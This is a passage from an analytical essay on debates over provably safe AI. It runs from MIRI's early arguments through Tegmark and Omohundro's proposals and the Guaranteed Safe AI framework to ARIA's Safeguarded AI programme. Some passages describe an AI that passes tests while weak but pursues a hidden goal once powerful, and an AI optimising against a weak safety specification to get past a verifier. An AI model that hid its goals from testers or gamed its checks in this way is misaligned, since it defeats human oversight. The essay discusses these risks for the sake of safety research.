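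Steinhardt had the impression that Yudkowsky didn't trust statistical guarantees at all. Yudkowsky answered that he trusted them for exactly what they guarantee. If someone draws a thousand times from a barrel whose contents never change and sees no failure, he would accept that the next draw has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. But an attempt in the real world after ten thousand successes in simulation is not another draw from the same barrel. He expected an AI's circumstances to change in many ways at once when it became superintelligent, and he did not believe testing could establish even a 90% chance that such a system would work.

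Muehlhauser compared making AI safe to sending a robot to Mars. Engineers test some parts statistically, prove certain properties of the system, and add spare hardware in case cosmic rays disrupt the electronics. Steinhardt thought the comparison supported his side, because a Mars rover only has to cope with a very restricted environment. Muehlhauser agreed that an AI would be much harder and saw that as a reason to do more of every kind of work. Amodei asked whether the extra complexity should make people try harder for formal guarantees or give up on them and think statistically.

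Yudkowsky agreed that logic is a poor fit for the outside world, which is uncertain, but he thought it suits transistors well. So he wanted theorems about the AI's reasoning rather than its environment. For example, programmers might try to prove that an AI revises its beliefs according to the rules of probability, though the beliefs themselves would remain uncertain and could be wrong. He added that exact probabilistic reasoning takes too much computation, and that even proving that an AI approximates it is probably impossible. He hoped instead for a proof that the AI could expect each rewrite of its own code to improve its reasoning, without a fresh chance of error each time. Muehlhauser compared this approach to existing work that verifies only the decision-making core of an autonomous system.

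This is far more modest than "provably friendly" AI, and it fits what Muehlhauser guessed in his footnote. It also shows that even the modest version was far away.

According to MIRI's summary, which all five participants approved, Steinhardt thought that statistical methods can be robust without strong assumptions and that logical approaches were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. So far he has been right about scaling. The most capable AI systems today are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data, and nobody has proved anything like Yudkowsky's theorem about them. We can't infer from this whether tests of such systems will still be informative once the systems are far more capable than the people testing them.

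The group then argued about an AI that maximises smiles. While it is weak, it can only make people smile by making them happy, so it passes every test. Once it is powerful enough, it fills the world with smiling faces and nobody is happy. Steinhardt called this an "extraordinarily dysfunctional AI". He argued that the world changes constantly, so a system that broke whenever its surroundings changed would never have become intelligent. Amodei found it strange that an AI could understand in detail what makes people smile and yet have such a crude goal.

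Yudkowsky replied that the AI in his example understands the difference between smiles and happiness. The programmers are confused, because they looked only at its behaviour and never knew its goal. He also thought that an AI tends to correct its mistaken beliefs but not its mistaken values. An AI that believes things fall upwards will keep failing until it changes its mind or breaks down, but if someone alters a tenth of its goals, no observation of the world would reveal the error.

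Karnofsky asked whether there wasn't a natural difference between what makes people say "Yay" and what they would call flourishing on reflection. Yudkowsky said that an AI would have no practical reason to work out what people would call flourishing unless it already cared about that. Amodei made perhaps the best objection, that many AIs capable of ending the world might first make mistakes about how the world works, and so fail before they became dangerous. Yudkowsky accepted that a safe AI has to work, but denied that an unsafe one must fail.

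I think Yudkowsky had the better argument in this exchange, since an AI can understand a distinction without caring about it. But the example is a poor argument for proofs about self-modification. If the smile-maximiser had proved that each rewrite preserved its goal, the result would have been just as bad. It would have helped to be able to look inside the AI and see what it was pursuing. Yudkowsky wanted that too, and spoke of a goal system "transparent to the program". He put only about a tenth of the work into getting the top-level goal rule right, and nine tenths into making sure that the rest of the AI kept following it through self-improvement. That split largely explains why MIRI's mathematics dealt with stability and not with what people value.

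### Did MIRI change its reasons?

The accusation came up again in August 2014 on the forum LessWrong. One critic wrote that MIRI wanted a provably friendly AI, which would need both a perfect definition of friendliness and a perfect proof, and that it was neglecting testing, confinement and fail-safes. A supporter replied by citing Muehlhauser's post. MIRI's side explained that its researchers used logic to build toy models, which could give them some idea of the problems they would face in controlling an AGI. Testing and failure analysis required more knowledge of the eventual system than anyone had.

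Another critic found this suspicious. He thought MIRI had once justified its research by saying that a self-improving AI must be provably right at the first attempt, then changed its justification when people attacked it and carried on with the same research. MIRI's defenders asked where anyone there had said that an AI must be provably right, and pointed out that nobody can write a specification that covers the whole universe. They wanted enough assurance before passing a point of no return, but never expected a final proof that an AI would stay friendly.

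The June 2013 announcement mostly clears MIRI of this charge. More than a year before the exchange, it gave the argument about accumulating risk and presented the mathematics as a first, unrealistic model. But a useful toy model is a much weaker reason to work on proofs than the one Yudkowsky gave in December 2008, when provable self-modification was part of the only route he could see. Someone who remembered that passage could reasonably feel that MIRI had lowered its claims.

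A different objection was that a fixed goal cannot be corrected. If people train an AI and keep adjusting it, they can tell it to stop doing something they dislike, but an AI that provably protects its original goal would have no reason to listen. MIRI's side referred critics to the idea of specifying the goal indirectly, so that the AI has to work out what people would want. In the October conversation, Yudkowsky had described a similar idea, a fixed top-level rule that would let the AI's goals change as it learned. This answers much of the objection, because the programmers no longer need to write down everything people value. But they still need to get the rule right, and if they get it wrong, a proof that the AI will always follow it makes things worse.

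### From proof to understanding

In a later essay, *MIRI's Approach*, MIRI justified its mathematics as a way to understand AI and hardly relied on proof. It chose problems by asking what researchers would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". For example, nobody knew how to program a computer the size of Jupiter to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. The computer would need to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world, and keep track of them even after discovering that atoms consist of smaller particles.

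MIRI hoped that solving such a problem would provide concepts for designing AI, though the solution itself wasn't meant to be run. Claude Shannon explained in 1950 how a computer with unlimited power could play perfect chess. Deep Blue, the practical program that beat the world champion 46 years later, did not search every possible game, but its designers needed concepts such as the game tree. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because chess has exact rules and Shannon already knew what counted as winning.

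The essay calls testing "essential, but not sufficient", and illustrates this with a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One of the resulting circuits had no oscillator of its own. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio aerial and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If a simulation of the board had left out radio waves, neither tests nor proofs based on it would have revealed this. The example is an equally good argument for understanding how a search can find unexpected solutions and for testing real hardware in more than one room.

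By 2019, people interested in AI safety were debating the strongest claim about proof among themselves. A post in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019) opened the discussion by separating two views. One is that it would be irresponsible to build powerful AI without something close to a proof that it will be beneficial. The other is that catastrophe is nearly inevitable without such a proof. Muehlhauser's "definitely won't work" belongs with the second. The poster was unsure about the first view and rejected the second, expecting less catastrophic failures with the same underlying causes to come first, so that people could notice and fix them. Someone else replied that nobody can really prove that an AI will be beneficial. He added that problems never seen in weaker systems may appear near human-level intelligence, and that mathematical analysis was the only way he knew to anticipate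 them.

One participant in the debate defended the pessimistic view without relying much on proofs. He compared AI to a program that sorts a list. The ideas needed to design a correct sorting method are often the same ones needed to prove it correct, so the proof takes little extra effort. If nobody can prove anything important about an AI, probably nobody understands it, and that lack of understanding is the real danger. He added that engineers can make a beam twice as strong as it needs to be, but nobody knows which number to double to make an AI safer.

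A missing proof is stronger evidence that a system is poorly understood when people who understand such systems can usually prove things about them. Suppose half of all designs are well understood, and only 1% of the others have a proof. If 90% of the well-understood designs have one, a design without a proof has a 9% chance of being well understood. If only 20% do, the chance is 45%, so the missing proof is weak evidence. Sorting is like the first case. Bridges are more like the second, because engineers understand them well without a theorem proving that a particular bridge will stand. An opponent in the same debate argued that ideas such as deception have no clean definition, though people can recognise the extreme cases. That would make AI more like a bridge, at least for the properties people care about most.

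On the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they are not demanding provably safe AI. They think that proving a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because the people writing the proof might be wrong about how the world works. They quote Einstein's remark that mathematics is certain only where it does not refer to reality. Even if such a proof were possible, they think getting it probably wouldn't be worth it. They approve of society taking justified risks, but they say AI developers are nowhere near that point and compare AI to a car heading for a cliff rather than one with faulty seatbelts.

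Much of this is consistent with Muehlhauser's 2013 argument, though it seems to reverse the slogan. He had already denied that anyone could guarantee friendliness, and in a footnote he had set aside proofs about the physical world. Yudkowsky and Soares are also just as pessimistic about AI whose makers don't understand it, and predict that if developers rush ahead with what they know now, everyone will die. In 2013, however, MIRI's message was that an AI needed a proof of correctness to have any chance, and its researchers were trying to develop the mathematics. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares wanted developers to stop. In their answer, they didn't mention proofs about an AI's internal reasoning as a way forward, or say what evidence short of a proof would convince them that a design was ready.

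## The later debate over provably safe AI

Ten years after Muehlhauser's post, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that proof is the only path to controllable AGI, a much stronger claim than his. They argue that however intelligent an AI becomes, it can't prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible.

Tegmark and Omohundro mostly want proofs about an AI's surroundings, whereas MIRI had hoped to prove things about the AI's own reasoning. Computers would run only programs that carried a proof that they meet a specification, and dangerous machines would check for a proof before acting. One of their examples is a DNA synthesis machine, which makes DNA from a sequence of letters that a customer supplies. Terrorists might have an AI design a virus and then order its DNA. If the machine required a proof of safety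 before operating, the AI's intelligence and goals wouldn't matter.

The plan doesn't require anyone to trust the AI. An untrusted AI can write a program and the proof about it, because a proof is easy to check even when it is hard to find. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a proof checker that is only 300 lines long. People would write the checker and, with help from AI, the specifications.

Tegmark and his colleagues want AI tools to extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, because they consider the networks themselves too messy to prove much about. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy case in which a tool analyzed a network that had learned to add and produced a Python program that did the same. His team then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones not in the network's training data. Safety, however, lacks the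 exact definition that addition has.

Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that AI safety requires proof. The theorem implies that any statement true in every situation a set of axioms allows has a proof from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

However, the theorem only implies a violation in some situation that the axioms allow, and that situation may be impossible in reality. Suppose the axioms for the DNA machine don't specify whether anyone can open its cover and bypass the controls. Then nobody can prove the machine safe, even if the manufacturer has welded the cover shut. Adding an axiom that the cover stays shut makes a proof possible without strengthening the cover.

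Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that only proof is enough is close to Muehlhauser's slogan that an unproved Friendly AI "definitely won't work". But Muehlhauser refused to promise certainty even with a proof, while Tegmark and Omohundro write that only proof provides "absolutely trustable information". They are more cautious in their list of unsolved problems, where they ask researchers to find out how large an error engineers make when they treat a physical device as a computation, and concede that an adversary with enough energy can probably destroy any hardware.

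### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) put forward a more careful version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The 17 authors included Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three components.

The world model predicts what could happen as a result of the AI's proposed output, with uncertainty included. For the DNA machine, it would predict what molecule the machine would make from a given sequence and, if necessary, what that molecule would do to people.

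The safety specification defines which predicted outcomes are acceptable, or how high the probability of a bad one is allowed to be. For example, it might allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per order that the machine makes a dangerous pathogen. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally choose such limits by collective deliberation.

The verifier takes the world model, the specification, and either the AI system or one of its outputs. It produces a guarantee that, if the world model is right, the system or output meets the specification. The DNA machine would fill an order only if it had this guarantee.

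Dalrymple and colleagues also require their machine to accept sequences that are good for human health, because otherwise it could avoid making pathogens by rejecting every order. The difficulty of proving that it never makes anything dangerous depends on what counts as dangerous. Suppose first that it means anything on a list of known pathogens. Someone would have to define how similar to a listed sequence an order must be before the machine rejects it. The model would have to cover the screening program, the computer that runs it, and the chemistry that makes the DNA. It wouldn't have to cover human biology. It also wouldn't have to predict what customers will do, because it could allow them to submit any sequence, just as seL4's model allows user programs to behave in any way. But the proof wouldn't cover a new pathogen that wasn't on the list.

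If "dangerous" means anything that could seriously harm people, the specification needs a definition of harm, and the world model has to predict the effects of molecules that nobody has made. Dalrymple and colleagues include machines that provably can't make "certain pathogens" among the easy early targets, but their worked example uses the broader meaning and needs a world model that relates molecular structure to disease.

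They don't insist on a proof that failure is impossible. They grade verifiers by what they provide:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–2 | Results of tests, either improvised or standardised |
| 3–5 | Results of increasingly thorough automated searches for failures |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 8 | A search that also shows how much remains uncovered when it stops |
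| 9 | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees. World models and specifications have their own scales, and one system can mix levels. For example, the DNA machine might have a very rigorous model of its electronics and a much rougher one of human disease.

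Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to allow for a world model that may be wrong. If a proof covers n steps, and the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, the system will meet its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the DNA machine's model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong about each order, the guaranteed chance of success is 99% over 1,000 orders, but only 37% over 100,000. In Yudkowsky's argument about a million rewrites, proof stopped the risk from growing with the number of steps, but here the risk can grow because the model could be wrong about each new order. Nobody can prove the value of ε, so someone has to estimate it.

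One remedy is to approve a system for a limited time and then verify it again. Another is to watch for signs that the world model is wrong and switch to a safe backup if they appear. Switching safely is easier for a DNA machine, which can stop, than for a car on a motorway.

This version of the idea is compatible with Muehlhauser's argument, because the guarantee holds only relative to a model and a specification that people might get wrong.

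### Estimates, guarantees and attackers

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that advocates of guaranteed safe AI were still promising far too much. He pointed out that no engineered system in the physical world has the kind of guarantee they describe. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proofs did not cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

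Dickson considers the DNA machine much harder. He argues that to predict how a new virus would affect someone, a computer would have to simulate the virus and the whole human body for years. In 2022, leading researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed data about the body to start from. When scientists at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

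These objections restate Muehlhauser's point that a formal description can leave out something important. Dickson goes further. He thinks nobody will have a good enough model for most serious AI threats in the near term.

Dalrymple and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They argue that if an AI can plan well enough to be a serious danger, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker needs to find only one dangerous sequence, while the verifier has to rule out all of them. Their better answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They acknowledge in a footnote that physics alone can't establish whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. They suggest inferring such facts cautiously from data, which is sensible, but the proof then relies on an estimate.

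Engineers can estimate how often drones crash or bridges fail, but Dickson would be much more interested in a guarantee that a DNA machine never makes a dangerous pathogen than in an estimate that it does so 1% of the time. A 1% failure rate would be intolerable, but the rate doesn't have to be zero. If the machines made a dangerous pathogen in one order in a billion, and filled a million orders a year worldwide, they would make one about once in a thousand years.

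The source of the figure matters more. An estimate based on tests is reliable only if future orders resemble the tested ones. A level 9 limit follows from the world model and covers every order that the model covers, but confidence in the model is itself an estimate. The overall risk for a physical machine is therefore always partly an estimate. Tegmark and Omohundro seem willing to accept this in other fields. They compare their proposal to the rules for new drugs, and Tegmark argued in his talk that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as drugs without them are. Drug regulators rely heavily on clinical trials, which produce estimates.

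Replying to Dickson in the discussion of the essay, Omohundro agreed that testing can give real limits on risk when the tests resemble actual use, but said that attackers look for the rare cases that testing misses. Suppose one possible sequence in a trillion is dangerous but gets past the DNA machine's screening. A million random tests would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who works out the sequence can make the machine fail every time.

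This is a strong reason to want a proof that covers every input, and it answers Dickson's claim that engineers need only expect estimates. But an attacker can also search for places where the world model is wrong, as happened with rowhammer. The value of ε for ordinary orders would then be far too low for the attacker's, and the 99% would no longer apply.

Omohundro also argued that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, instead of having to verify whatever systems they already have. For example, a manufacturer could give the DNA machine a small, separate controller that only screens orders. That would make both the proof and the model of the machine simpler. It wouldn't help with the biology, since nobody designed the human body to be easy to verify.

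Omohundro gave bridges as an example of what formal engineering could achieve. Engineers have precise rules for building them, and an AI could supply a proof that its design follows those rules. Someone replied that the rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and still bring it down. This objection repeats Muehlhauser's worry that a specification could be wrong. Omohundro accepted that current engineering practice would not withstand powerful adversaries, and saw that as a reason to develop stricter rules and prove that designs meet them.

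When the discussion turned to a ship that had lost power and destroyed a bridge in Baltimore, another participant pointed out that circuit diagrams don't show power supplies failing, and that a proof from basic physics would be impossible. Omohundro agreed that engineers can't prevent physical failures in general, but he hoped they could put accurate limits on the probability of failure and contain the damage. That position is much closer to Muehlhauser's than "absolutely trustable information" is.

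### Which DNA machine?

One reader complained that Dickson had attacked the wrong proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested a machine that can't make certain pathogens, and their proposal doesn't require simulating the human body. Omohundro similarly said that deciding which DNA sequences are safe was not among his early goals.

This reply works for the machine with a list. But Tegmark and Omohundro raised the more ambitious version before Dickson did. In 2023, they imagined biochemical AI that would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans". The worked example from 2024 also concerns harm in general.

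A programmer in the discussion explained why the ambitious version is much harder. To prove that a program resists attack, engineers need a model of the program and of what attackers can do to it. To prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, they would need a model of everyone else's software, including the bugs. Proving that a DNA machine obeys its screening rule is like the first task, but proving that its products can never hurt anyone would require a model of the biology they might affect. None of Omohundro's replies solves this problem, though he said his main aim was to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, which is often easier.

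Dickson also raised a difficulty that Muehlhauser's post doesn't mention. Even if a proof about a DNA machine is correct, a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine they have matches the one in the proof and has no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. The problem is worse for a chatbot on a distant server. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its cryptographic keys, and Omohundro would add trustworthy records of how each part was made and maintained. These measures would help, but Dickson expects that buyers would also need intensive, continuous inspections.

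Not all the critics rejected the approach. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk from October 2024, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said he liked formal verification and wanted it in a portfolio of methods, but thought many papers substantially overclaimed.

### When proof becomes cheap

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro reported that an AI system could prove 82.6% of the theorems in a large mathematical library. They forecast that AI might soon prove properties of programs far faster and better than was then possible. Dickson agreed that AI would probably help with proofs, but he saw little evidence that it would transform modelling and specification before superintelligence arrived, when it would be too late.

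The forecast about proof has held up well. In November 2025, *Nature* published work by Hubert and colleagues on Olympiad-level formal reasoning, and by December 2026 AI systems were producing machine-checked proofs of major theorems. A proof on the scale of seL4's no longer seems justified only for a few critical programs.

Making proofs easier to produce directly reduces only one of the three risks in the earlier bound, the risk that a proof is wrong. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has reached a similar view. In *Safeguarded AI*, the agency's programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that as proof scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Ammann wants tools that find edge cases and hidden assumptions for people to examine. The thesis also considers it an open problem whether a proof describes the actual system, the question Dickson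 raised.

AI also helps indirectly by making it practical for engineers to verify the connecting code, where Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs, and to model more of the hardware. It can repeat the Fonseca group's test of specifications, which uses deliberately broken code, thousands of times. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to criticise specifications and find cases where two candidate specifications differ. But theorem proving can't show whether a new protein is toxic if the axioms don't contain the necessary biology, so someone still has to do the experiments.

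A bad specification could even become more dangerous if proofs were easy to produce. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure of harm that works in normal situations can fail when an AI optimises against it. If the specification for the DNA machine forbids only exact copies of listed sequences, an AI can supply a valid proof for a machine that gives almost no protection.

### ARIA's programme

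ARIA has put £59 million into these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme grew out of Dalrymple's (2023) *Mathematics for Safe AI*, which suggested combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs. The programme initially aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks what it does.

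In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. In an interview in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI had advanced faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities he needed would probably arrive without ARIA's help. The agency put more effort into tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, events had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became technical adviser. In her thesis, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

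In August 2026, ARIA reorganised its portfolio and moved Safeguarded AI into a research area called Trust Everything, Everywhere. The change affected no active funding, and the agency says the original remit continues in full. ARIA's *Funded projects* still lists an active Oxford project on formally certifying AI agents in the world. The Safeguarded AI programme is due to end in late 2027.

By December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to attempt proofs that would otherwise be impractical. Teams have to state their assumptions and the attacks they are defending against, and a separate team then tries to break each verified system. Ammann notes that an earlier US defence programme had shown that verified components such as seL4 could withstand sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

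ARIA changed its focus because of fast AI progress and slow politics, and doesn't say its original goal was impossible. But it now focuses on systems whose requirements engineers can state most precisely. A team could use the same methods to verify the screening software in a DNA synthesizer, though biologists would still have to decide which sequences it should flag.
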